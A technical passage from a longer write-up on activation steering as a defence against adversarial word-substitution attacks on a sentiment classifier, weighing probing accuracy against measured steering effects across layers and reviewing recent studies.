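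Pairing each attacked review with its own original makes the two sets match in subject, style and original label, but does not remove an imbalance in how the labels flipped. In the example, 70% of reviews moved by −6 on the sentiment axis and 30% by +6, so the average displacement is (−2.4, 1). The sentiment component is now twice as large. Pairing would have worked better in an early layer, where the hidden states may still reflect the original sentiment.

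Balancing removes this component. The defender takes equal numbers of attacks on positive and negative reviews, or computes a mean difference for each original label and averages the two. Here the separate vectors are (−6, 1) and (6, 1), and their average is (0, 1), which has no sentiment component. But a small random sample from a balanced population can still be unbalanced. With 50 independently drawn inputs in each set, the sentiment component has a standard error of 0.6, more than half the size of the adversarial component. With 5,000 in each set, the standard error falls to 0.06. Choosing exactly equal numbers avoids this error for sentiment, but not for properties that the defender hasn't thought to balance.

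Subtracting the balanced vector doesn't correct the sentiment score itself. An attacked review moves from (−3, 1) to (−3, 0) and still has the wrong label unless later layers recalculate the sentiment. The subtraction can help only at a layer where the attack has changed the activations but not yet the sentiment score, or where later layers can undo the change to the score. If the repair rate drops sharply after balancing, the original vector was probably pushing reviews towards one class.

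The separate vectors could repair both groups, since a successfully attacked review that the classifier now labels negative must have been positive. The defender would subtract (−6, 1) from flagged reviews predicted negative and (6, 1) from those predicted positive. But with two classes this amounts to reversing the prediction on every flagged review, which the defender could do directly without a steering vector.

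According to *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), people have not always reviewed steering datasets carefully. The honesty data of Herbster and colleagues are a good model for pairing the two sets. Their honest and dishonest prompts describe the same role and the same past mistake, and differ only in a closing instruction to report the mistake truthfully or deflect.

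### Early comparisons of the two directions

Marks and Tegmark compared the probe's direction and the mean difference as steering vectors in LLaMA-2, a family of language models. They trained logistic regression on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and computed the mean difference. They then gave the model statements about Spanish vocabulary to label as true or false, and shifted its hidden states along each direction. They scored the effect of each shift on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true statements, or the reverse.

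In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction from the city statements scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false, while the mean difference direction scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two directions were nevertheless about equally accurate at classifying the vocabulary statements. The mean difference scored higher in seven of eight conditions, but the gap was usually much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

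Part of this advantage comes from step length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that one step moved the average false statement's score along that direction to the average true statement's score. The probe's step is therefore always shorter than the mean difference's, and the ratio of their lengths is the cosine between the two directions. At layer A, for instance, the probe's step would be 0.73 times as long.

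Marks and Tegmark also tried to balance their data by adding negated statements such as "The city of Baghdad is not in China". In the original statements, true endings are more probable than false ones, and negation reverses this. The mean difference then steered better in both models. In the smaller one, its two scores rose from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97. But when they combined "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements, its scores in the smaller model fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. They could not explain the drop.

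Judging a vector by its steering effect alone can mislead. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference between texts with probable and improbable endings, which had nothing to do with truth. Its steering effect in the smaller model still scored 0.70 and 0.54. They suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate strongly (0.95) in the vocabulary statements.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

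Sadeghi and Becker removed the problem of unequal steps in the three models whose probing curves they measured. They also tested a whole family of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a large λ gives almost exactly the mean difference. λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At layer A, where τ is 1, setting λ to τ gives (1, −0.475), halfway between the two directions in the table. The added term also makes the formula usable when there are fewer examples than dimensions and Σ therefore has no inverse.

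They measured each direction's side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences. They then compared the directions' effects on truthfulness and sentiment, using each direction at the strength that produced the same side effect, so that none would look better merely because it disturbed the model more.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The best directions for probing and steering differed in this way in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The criterion allowed some overlap between the best directions for each task,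 but 55 of the 59 cases had none.

In the main experiment, the probe and the steering used different texts. For sentiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the comparison with matched texts. The table scales steering effects so that the mean difference has an effect of 1. They chose the "best direction" on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

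| Concept | Model | Probe-like direction (λ = τ), different texts | Probe-like direction, matched texts | Best direction, different texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
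| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank to 31% in Qwen. A defender who probes and steers the same reviews is closer to the matched condition. The figures for truthfulness in Gemma are high because the matched prompt left out an instruction, which cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds.

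Intermediate directions also beat the mean difference in the layer sweep, which used different texts. They did better on sentiment at every layer where the mean difference had an effect, and on truthfulness at some layers, including layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA. They also did better on truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen when the hidden states were rotated instead of having a vector added, but the rotation method allowed them a larger change on the test prompts. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default, but a few intermediate values of λ are worth trying.

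A simple calculation explains most of these results. If the model responds only to the part of a push along δ, a direction's effect is proportional to its cosine with δ multiplied by the size of the largest push that stays within the allowed side effect. Near the probe end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the largest push was only 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the mean difference. Across the family, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. But the calculation underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so the part of the push at right angles to δ must also have helped in those cases.

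Gemma's results are another reason not to rely too heavily on d′ along the mean difference. Its mean difference barely separated true from false answers, with an AUROC of 0.596, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.34. Yet steering with it changed the margin between true and false answers by 0.56 nats (units of log-probability), compared with 0.60 in Qwen and 0.33 in LLaMA. Sadeghi and Becker find that much of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that are useful for neither detecting the concept nor steering it. These directions add spread to the projected scores, which lowers d′, but they may have little effect on the output.

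All of these comparisons measured changes in the probabilities of words or answers. For a sentiment classifier under attack, a comparable side effect would be a changed label on an unaltered review. The defender could adjust each direction's strength until this happens to, say, 1% of unaltered reviews, then compare the directions' repair rates for each original label.

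## Where subtracting the vector changes the decision

The fifth premise of *Harnessing Internal Representations* is that subtracting the vector at the layer with the highest probing accuracy corrects the classifier's decision. Whether the subtraction corrects the decision depends on how the layers above respond, which probing accuracy doesn't measure. A short derivation shows what determines the effect. For a 12-layer classifier, the defender can also measure the effect at every layer with little compute.

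### The effect of a small push

Let the margin m be the classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", so that a review gets the label "positive" when m is above zero. The layers above k compute the margin from the hidden state h at layer k, which makes it a function m_k(h). The gradient of this function, g_k(h), is a list of 768 numbers. Each is the rate at which the margin rises as the corresponding number in h rises. For a small strength α, subtracting αv changes the margin by

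m_k(h − αv) − m_k(h) ≈ −α g_k(h)ᵀv

If the defender subtracts the vector from several tokens, their dot products add up.

Suppose an attacked positive review has a margin of −0.8. If gᵀv is −0.5 at layer 6, subtracting the vector there at strength 1 raises the margin to −0.3, and the label stays wrong. Strength 2 raises it to 0.2 and restores the label. If gᵀv is only −0.1 at layer 9, restoring the label requires a strength above 8, where the approximation may no longer hold. If the vector is at right angles to the gradient, subtracting a small multiple of it has almost no effect on the margin, even if a probe separates the classes well at that layer.

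Probing accuracy doesn't measure this gradient. When the classes are normally distributed, the accuracy of the best linear probe depends only on the mean difference and the within-class covariance at layer k. If you froze the first eight layers of a classifier and retrained the rest from scratch, probing accuracy at layer 8 would stay the same, but the gradient there could change completely. In ordinary classifiers the two may still be correlated, because training shapes all the layers together.

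One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g_k at every layer, so 500 pairs of passes are enough to estimate how a small push at each of the 12 layers would affect 500 attacked reviews. Averaging −gᵀv separately for originally positive and originally negative reviews would show whether subtracting the vector pushes both groups towards their correct labels. The estimate becomes less accurate as the push gets larger.

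### One vector and two kinds of error

If the classifier ends in a linear output, the margin just before it is m = wᵀh + b, where w is the output matrix's row for "positive" minus its row for "negative", and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every review, and the approximation becomes exact:

m(h − αv) = m(h) − α wᵀv

The last term doesn't contain h, so every review's margin shifts by the same amount. *RAPTOR* (2026), which uses logistic regression probes for steering, derives the same property for a probe's score.

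A fixed shift can't correct both attacked positive reviews, whose margins must rise, and attacked negative reviews, whose margins must fall. A shift of +1 corrects attacked positive reviews with margins between −1 and 0, but it moves attacked negative reviews further into the wrong class. It also mislabels unaltered negative reviews with margins between −1 and 0.

Adjusting the strength for each review doesn't remove the limit. *RAPTOR* uses, for each input, the smallest strength that brings the probe's probability to a target, and doesn't change inputs that already meet it. The shifts under this rule differ in size but all have the same sign.

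The standard output heads of BERT and RoBERTa are not quite linear. They multiply the classification token's final hidden state by a 768-by-768 matrix and add a constant to each result. They then apply tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1, and compute the class scores from the outputs. Subtracting a vector from the final hidden state shifts each tanh input by an amount that is the same for every review. But tanh is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so the shift in each output varies from review to review.

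In principle this allows one vector to repair both kinds of error. Take a head with three tanh units whose outputs add up to the margin. Let subtracting the vector raise the first unit's input by 1, lower the second's by 1 and leave the third's unchanged:

| | Inputs to tanh before | Margin before | Inputs to tanh after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked positive review | (0, −3, 0.5) | −0.53 | (1, −4, 0.5) | +0.22 |
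| Attacked negative review | (3, 0, −0.5) | +0.53 | (4, −1, −0.5) | −0.22 |

For the positive review, the second unit is already on the flat part of the curve, so only the first responds much. For the negative review, the first unit is on the flat part, so only the second responds much. These numbers are contrived, and a real head may behave almost like a linear one. At very large strengths, nearly all the units end up on the flat parts, and every review gets nearly the same margin. The fixed-shift limit holds exactly for a vector subtracted after the tanh.

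Earlier layers have more room to escape the limit, because the gradient there depends on the review. Suppose a hidden state contains a sentiment score s and a number a that is 1 for attacked reviews and 0 for others, and that a later layer computes

m = s(1 − 2a)

This layer reverses the sentiment whenever the sign of an attack is present. The margin's gradient with respect to a is −2s, which has opposite signs for positive and negative reviews. Subtracting the vector (0, 1) from an attacked review therefore changes its margin by 2s. With s = 1 the margin rises from −1 to 1, and with s = −1 it falls from 1 to −1. This restores both original labels. The subtraction works only before the layer that combines the two numbers.

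### Reading the 80% repair rate

Suppose 40 of the students' 50 attacked reviews were originally positive. A vector that only pushes reviews towards "positive" could then repair all 40 and none of the other 10, which would match the reported rate of almost 80%.

The post doesn't report how many reviews had each label, so this may not be what happened. If there were 25 of each, a push toward one label could repair at most half of the reviews, and 40 repairs would have to include at least 15 from each group. That would be good evidence that the vector does more than favour one label.

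Even with a known split, 50 reviews is a small sample, so a repair rate of 40 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The repair rate should also be compared with a baseline above zero, because many attacked reviews lie so close to the decision boundary that an arbitrary disturbance may repair some of them.

### What later layers do with the change

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final hidden state after steering as

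h + αv + R(α)

where h is the state at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that later blocks add, which may reinforce or cancel the vector. The paper proves that R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes, because each block normalizes its input before using it. Later blocks can therefore cancel a small push completely but not an arbitrarily large one.

That proof doesn't carry over directly to BERT, which normalizes the running sum after every block. If the defender subtracts a very large vector from every token in BERT, the vector outweighs the original state, and the normalized states become nearly identical for all reviews. The classifier then gives them all the same label. This would repair every attacked review that originally had that label, so a high repair rate at a large strength doesn't necessarily mean the defense works.

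Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found a case where later layers cancelled the effect of steering. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its hidden states. They steered around layer 9 of 32 because the probes were close to their best there. Adding the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes on other layers detected the change at the steered layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

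Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers correcting the change. But steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer, so the fading may have more to do with the probe's direction than with the layer. This is encouraging for the students, who also steered with the mean difference.

Such corrections also occur in experiments that delete parts of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarizes several in which other components made up for the missing one. One explanation is that the compensation comes partly from layer normalization and partly from a few neurons that counteract the deletion. But an edit's effect does not always fade. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), an edit at layer 16 still clearly affected the hidden states at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31, and the strength that brought them closest to the target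 data was similar at every layer.

Steering at several layers may help when the effect of steering at one layer fades. *PIVOT* (2026) steered a language model towards particular teaching moves by changing 12 layers between 6 and 28. This worked better for every move than changing layer 20 alone, even when the single vector was scaled up to match the combined length of the 12 vectors. However, layer 20 was chosen from earlier research, not from a sweep, so a better single layer might have narrowed the gap.

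An injection can also take effect many layers after the one that receives it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to write down each intermediate state of a puzzle, then edited its internal record of one state at layer 12. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model continued from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. In one version, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, ten layers after the edit, removed 94% of the effect.

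They also tested vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the effect on the task, and much of the effect remained only when they subtracted it late in the network. The model kept depending on the vector through many layers, rather than quickly turning it into a change that would last without it.

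The size of these vectors matters for the students' defence. Shih and colleagues compared prompts whose examples demonstrated the task correctly with prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two hidden states in one model, and 26 times as long in the other. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct states at every remaining layer. When scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced less than 2% of that effect.

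A mean difference at strength 1 is close to natural size by construction, so subtracting it might have equally little effect. But Shih and colleagues changed only the last token, while the faulty examples remained at other positions. A defender who corrects only the classification token in a middle layer also leaves the other tokens unchanged. Subtracting the vector from every token might avoid this problem.

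### Measuring the effect directly

Because later layers can respond to a steering vector in so many ways, the most reliable way to choose a layer is to try them all. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the developers of contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method based on the mean difference, steered at every layer and kept the one with the largest effect on the model's answers. Researchers looking for a "refusal direction", which controls whether a chatbot declines a request, likewise compared vectors from many layers by how much they changed refusals.

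The safety study picks its detection layer by AUROC but uses a separate metric to pick layers for steering. It adds each layer's mean difference in turn and measures how far the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript moves towards its judgement of transcripts that do show the behaviour. It then steers the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect. These layers included the detection layer for only one of three behaviours.

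The study's results also show why the metric should match the goal. When the researchers steered the model on unfamiliar conversations with the mean difference for "high-stakes" situations, its judgement moved by 134% of the full gap. But its replies barely changed, with their rating rising from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 10. A text classifier avoids this problem because its label is the behaviour the defender wants to correct.

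On role-playing scenarios, adding and subtracting the vector both moved the judgement towards "deceptive". Adding twice the mean difference for deception moved it by 0.35 of the gap, and subtracting the same amount moved it by 0.12. This is a reason to doubt the students' inference from the effect of addition to the effect of subtraction. It isn't a direct test of their defence, though, because the transcripts showed no deception that subtraction could have removed.

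In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested steering at every layer of two chat models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question and layer, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference in log-probability between the two answers against strength. The slope is a measured counterpart of gᵀv, averaged over that range.

The best layer varied from question to question. On average, it was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in the 32-layer model and 6.5 layers from it in the 40-layer model. Choosing the best layer for each question would have raised the average slope by 55% in the first model and 86% in the second. That choice requires knowing the right answer, but a small network trained to predict the layer from the prompt also did better than a fixed layer. If the best layer varies as much across attacked reviews, no single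 layer will be best for all of them.

The sweep costs little for a classifier. With 12 layers, 5 strengths and 500 reviews, it takes

12 × 5 × 500 = 30,000 forward passes

The layers of a BERT-sized model have about 85 million weights, so processing a 25-token review takes around 4 billion arithmetic operations, and the whole sweep takes around 130 trillion. A modern graphics processor can do that in minutes at most. Saving each review's hidden states and running only the layers above the injection point would cut the work by more than half.

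Steering takes much more time and compute to test on a model that writes text. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had another language model judge 100 responses for each combination of layer and strength. Generating the 100 responses took 4 to 5 minutes, and judging them took about 30 seconds. At that rate, testing 60 combinations would take about five hours. Their experiments used an estimated 4,000 GPU-hours.

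When a search takes this much compute, it makes sense to narrow it with a quick measurement of the hidden states. Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers where the differences between paired prompts pointed in the most similar directions. They needed about 40% fewer trials to get within 5% of the best result in a run, although the restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 cases. The students' rule offers a similar saving, but this amounts to only minutes for a 12-layer classifier.

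Robertson and colleagues also found that some concepts steer well across many layers and strengths, while others work only in a narrow range. A sweep at one fixed strength could therefore miss a layer that works well at a different strength.

### Controls for a sound sweep

The defender needs three separate sets of reviews, one each for computing the vectors, choosing the layer and strength, and reporting the result. All versions of a review, altered and unaltered, belong in the same set. Without a separate test set, choosing the best of many settings inflates the result, just as it inflates the best layer's probing accuracy. Suppose the 500 reviews used for selection include 250 attacked ones, and all 60 settings truly repair 80% of them. If their measurement errors were independent, the best setting would appear to repair about 86%.

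Repair rates should be reported separately for originally positive and originally negative reviews, with equal numbers of each. Choosing the setting by the lower of the two rates avoids favoring a vector that mostly pushes reviews toward one label. A vector that repairs 95% of one group and 5% of the other then scores 5%, while one that repairs 60% of both scores 60%.

The defender should also measure accuracy on unaltered reviews, again separately for each label. If a detector decides which reviews to correct, the test has to include it. For example, if the detector wrongly flags 20% of unaltered reviews, and subtracting the vector makes the classifier mislabel 10% of those, accuracy falls by two percentage points.

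Random vectors of the same length show how many repairs come from disturbing reviews near the boundary, but they are a weak control on their own because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given gradient. Shih and colleagues tested two models. In one, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.54 on their scale, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of the same length, but three other vectors, including one for a different task, had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In the other model, the intended vector reached 0.82 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.09.

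A defender should therefore also test some vectors with more structure. One is the mean difference between unaltered positive and negative reviews, which measures what a shift in sentiment alone can achieve. Another is the mean difference between adversarial and benign examples after shuffling their labels.

The defence needs the same cross-attack test as the probe. The defender would choose the vector, layer and strength using one attack and measure repair on the other. Rerunning both attacks against the defended classifier would also be useful, since an attacker could search for word changes that still work after the subtraction.

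The defender can also separate the effect of the extraction layer from that of the injection layer by computing a vector at each of the 12 layers and subtracting each vector at every layer. With the same strengths and reviews, this 12-by-12 grid takes 360,000 forward passes, which is still modest. All vectors should have the same length relative to the typical hidden state at the injection layer, so that the grid compares directions and not sizes.

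*Spectral Archaeology* (2026), a preprint, reports the effect of adding the same vector at two layers of a language model. The vector was the mean difference between active and passive sentences at layer 2, and the gain from adding it was 10.7 times smaller at layer 20 than at layer 2. The comparison doesn't include a vector computed at layer 20, so it can't show whether layer 20 is a poor place to steer or needs a different vector.

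The students' rule covers only the diagonal of the grid, where the vector is extracted and injected at the same layer. If repair rates vary mainly with the injection layer, the extraction layer matters little, and the defender should choose the injection layer by its measured effect. If they vary mainly with the extraction layer, probing accuracy is more likely to be a useful guide.

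## Tests of separability as a guide to the steering layer

Trying every layer is slow for models that generate text, so several groups have tested three measures of separability as ways to narrow the search. Probing accuracy depends on the best direction a trained probe can find. The discriminability index d′, as these groups use it, measures separation only along the mean difference, which is the direction they then steer along. Fisher-type scores also use the mean difference, but compare variation between the classes with total variation.

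### Probing peaks and steering peaks

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) challenge the students' rule most directly in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They steered emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images: Qwen2.5-Omni (28 layers), Phi-4-Multimodal (32) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36). They used 375 samples covering five emotions, with 25 each of texts, recordings and images per emotion. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to recognize the emotion. They also computed the mean difference between samples with a target emotion and neutral ones, then removed two dominant directions that all the samples shared. They added the resulting vector at one layer at a time, always with the same length relative to the hidden state. A separate emotion classifier scored the model's text, and they measured the steering effect as the rise in the target emotion's average probability.

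| Model | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Distance | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0. They decided in advance that either of two results would count against choosing a layer by probing accuracy: a gap of at least five layers between the layer with the highest probing accuracy and the layer with the largest steering effect, or a correlation below 0.30 between probing accuracy and steering effect. In all three models, the gap was at least five layers, but the correlation was at least 0.30, so layers with higher probing accuracy tended to steer somewhat better.

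For Qwen, the distance between the best layers for probing and steering counts less against choosing a layer by probing than its size suggests. The probes were trained on sound or images and tested on text, so the probing curve measures transfer between media rather than ordinary accuracy. The curve had reached 95% of its peak by layer 20, the best layer for steering. Transfer accuracy was around 56% on 125 texts, so layer 20 was less than three percentage points below the peak, while the standard error is more than four. Treating layers within the margin of error as tied would have kept layer 20 as a candidate.

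The peak in MiniCPM is uncertain for a different reason. When Wang and colleagues steered the model toward joy at four layers together, the probability of joy rose by only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12. If steering hardly works in this model, one layer may have come out best by chance.

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the right place is about 26 times as strong as steering at the probe-best layer. It comes from joy in Qwen:

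| Injection layers | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 alone | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27 alone (probe-best) | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

The 26-fold gap is between four injections and one. The gap between single layers is about sevenfold, but the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and the two intervals overlap. Ratios are also unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, and using four layers instead of one added another 0.40, although Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to position.

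The full sweep of Qwen's layers is better evidence, with 100 generated texts per layer for each emotion and strength. Joy again peaked at layer 18, with a rise of 0.194, and steering had almost no effect at layers 25 to 27. The peaks for anger (0.079) and sadness (0.040) were much lower. When GPT-5.5 replaced the emotion classifier as judge of the four-layer injections, the effect on joy fell to 0.246 and the effects on anger and sadness almost vanished. The evidence against steering at the last layer is therefore fairly strong for joy in one model and weaker elsewhere.

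Results vary more among speech recognizers. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested three, each with a 24-layer encoder. Two of them, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, have output heads that assign characters directly to short slices of the recording instead of writing text word by word, so they are the most similar to a text classifier of the models discussed here. Bourrel and colleagues trained probes for the speaker's sex, age and accent. They then shifted the hidden states of a group with many recognition errors towards those of a group with fewer, and measured the change in the word error rate.

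In Whisper, the third recognizer, the rank correlation between probing accuracy for sex and the benefit of steering with the mean difference was 0.004. Probing accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. In HuBERT, the correlation for age was 0.643, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. When steering used the probe's weights instead, the correlations were −0.29 for sex in Whisper and 0.51 for age in HuBERT on a second set of recordings. Choosing the layer by probing accuracy therefore worked for age in HuBERT but was useless for sex in Whisper, although the method was the same and the encoders had the same depth.

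Both correlations are somewhat uncertain. Among the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran, the largest improvement reduced the share of wrong words from 11.96% to 11.27%, on 36 recordings. When effects are this small, noise alone can pull a correlation towards zero. The correlation of 0.643 had a p-value of 0.001, but that calculation treats the layers as interchangeable, even though neighbouring layers usually give similar results.

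The HuBERT result also depended on how the probe's labels were defined. The probe that peaked at layer 13 separated teenagers from speakers in their forties, the same contrast as the steering vector. A probe for all five age groups peaked at layer 8. This is a reason to train a probe for attacked reviews on exactly the sets used to compute the vector.

### Why the best layer to read may be too late to steer

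Wang and colleagues explain their result with the logit lens. A language model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier hidden state, which roughly shows what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

They tracked the vocabulary rank of the target emotion word across Qwen's layers in 90 runs. Its median rank was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Steering worked best around layer 19, and probe accuracy had nearly levelled off by layer 20. On their account, a vector works best when the emotion is already stably represented but the model has not yet selected a word, which happens at layer 23. By layer 27, it is too late for the vector to change that word.

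The order fits, but steering and probing are only one layer apart. Wang and colleagues had fixed three hypotheses beforehand. One, that the model would commit before the probe levelled off, failed. Another, that steering would peak within four layers of commitment, passed exactly at the limit. Steering too late can't be the whole explanation either, because a vector added to the last hidden state still changes the score of every word directly. If it has no effect on joy, it doesn't favour joyful words enough at that strength.

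They also express the idea as a formula with two factors:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here p(L) is the probing accuracy at layer L and L_max is the last layer. The first factor is zero until probing accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The second shrinks as fewer layers remain and reaches zero when τ or fewer are left. A made-up classifier with 12 layers shows how the two trade off, with τ set to 0:

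| Layer | Probing accuracy | Product with θ = 0.5 | Product with θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 78% | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 76% | 0 | 0 |

The probe is best at layer 10, but the formula selects layer 6 or layer 8, depending on θ. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model by searching for values that predicted its steering peak. The resulting predictions matched Qwen's peak at layer 20 and missed Phi-4's peak at layer 15 by one layer. This is a weak test because two parameters were fitted to each peak. Even with this fitting, the formula predicted layer 10 for MiniCPM, whose measured peak was layer 19. The probe does well early in that model, when many layers remain, so both factors in the formula favour an early layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to each architecture, sets the earliest layer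 at which steering can work.

For a sentiment classifier, the formula wrongly predicts no effect at the last layer when τ is 0. A vector subtracted just below the output head changes the class scores directly, so steering there could change many labels, though mostly by favouring one class.

Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about 50% and 75% of the way through the network, roughly where steering worked best in all three models. In a 12-layer classifier, this means the seventh to ninth layers. Three models are few for such a general recommendation, and the range covers a quarter of the network.

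### Changing the probe's answer without changing the output

The probe can also mislead a defender who uses it to test the vector by subtracting the vector and checking whether the inputs still look adversarial. In speech experiments on Wav2Vec2, for example, Bourrel and colleagues took a probe's direction from male to female voices and added it to the layer 4 activations of men's recordings. One layer later, a probe classed 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8.09%, but the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%.

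Later layers had undone the change. At the end of the encoder, the probe classed 40.6% of the steered recordings as female, compared with 39.7% without steering. But a lasting change didn't guarantee a large improvement either. In Whisper, a similar vector raised the share classed as female at the last encoder layer from 5.1% to 96.5%, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. The largest improvement, in HuBERT, came from a vector that moved far fewer recordings across the probe's boundary, raising the share classed as female from 2.8% to 47.2%.

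These failures may be due more to the choice of property than to the choice of layer. Nobody has shown that a recognizer makes errors because it represents the speaker's sex, and if that isn't the cause, no layer is a good place to change that representation. The students' defence is better motivated because the word changes did cause the classifier's errors, though the probe may not detect the effect responsible.

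### Separation along the steering vector

The evidence is more favourable when separability is measured along the steering direction. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by d′ along the mean difference. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and a preference for short-term rewards, in three chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each question had two answers, A and B, one of which expressed the behaviour. For each behaviour, they computed the vectors from 300 questions, used 50 to choose settings and tested on another 50.

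A full search covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, or 110 runs. Hundia and colleagues compared it with steering only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes five runs, and with trying the three highest-ranked layers, which takes 15. They scored each shortcut by the share of the possible improvement that it recovered:

recovered share = (accuracy at the selected layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at the best layer − unsteered accuracy)

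For example, one model chose the answer that expressed corrigibility (accepting correction) 44% of the time without steering. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised this to 84%, and steering at the best layer raised it to 92%. Choosing the layer by d′ therefore recovered 40 of 48 points, or 83%, which was also the median over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. The three highest-ranked layers recovered a median of 97%.

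Some of the choices behind these medians were poor. By the reported accuracies, the top layer recovered less than two thirds of the possible improvement in five of the 15 combinations. For sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the score from 86% to 82%, although even the best layer reached only 88%. Clean separation didn't guarantee a good choice of layer either. The hallucination vectors had a high d′, but the top layer recovered only 27% to 63% of their possible improvement.

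The layer range may also have made a good layer easier to find. Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers because earlier work had found steering weak there, so they used d′ only to choose among the more promising ones. Their comparison doesn't include a layer picked at random from the same range, which might also recover a good share of the improvement. The result for three layers doesn't test d′ alone, because they chose among the three using steering results on the 50 validation questions.

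When the models wrote full answers, the result depended on which hidden states were used to compute the vector. The top layer recovered a median of 89% with an average over the answer's tokens, 80% with the last token before the answer, and 33% with the answer's last token. The corresponding figures for the top three layers were 100%, 99% and 90%. Anyone steering a text classifier faces a similar choice between the classification token and an average over tokens, and a layer ranking computed for one may not suit the other.

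*TopoSteer* supplies the missing comparison with random choice. It tests several ways to rank layers, including LayerNavigator, an earlier method whose score is

S = D + C

D is a Fisher-type score equal to the variation between the two classes along the steering vector divided by the total variation. C is the average cosine between the steering vector and the displacement of each matched pair. C is 1 if all the displacements point the same way and close to 0 if they scatter.

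D and d′ are closely related. With equally large classes,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

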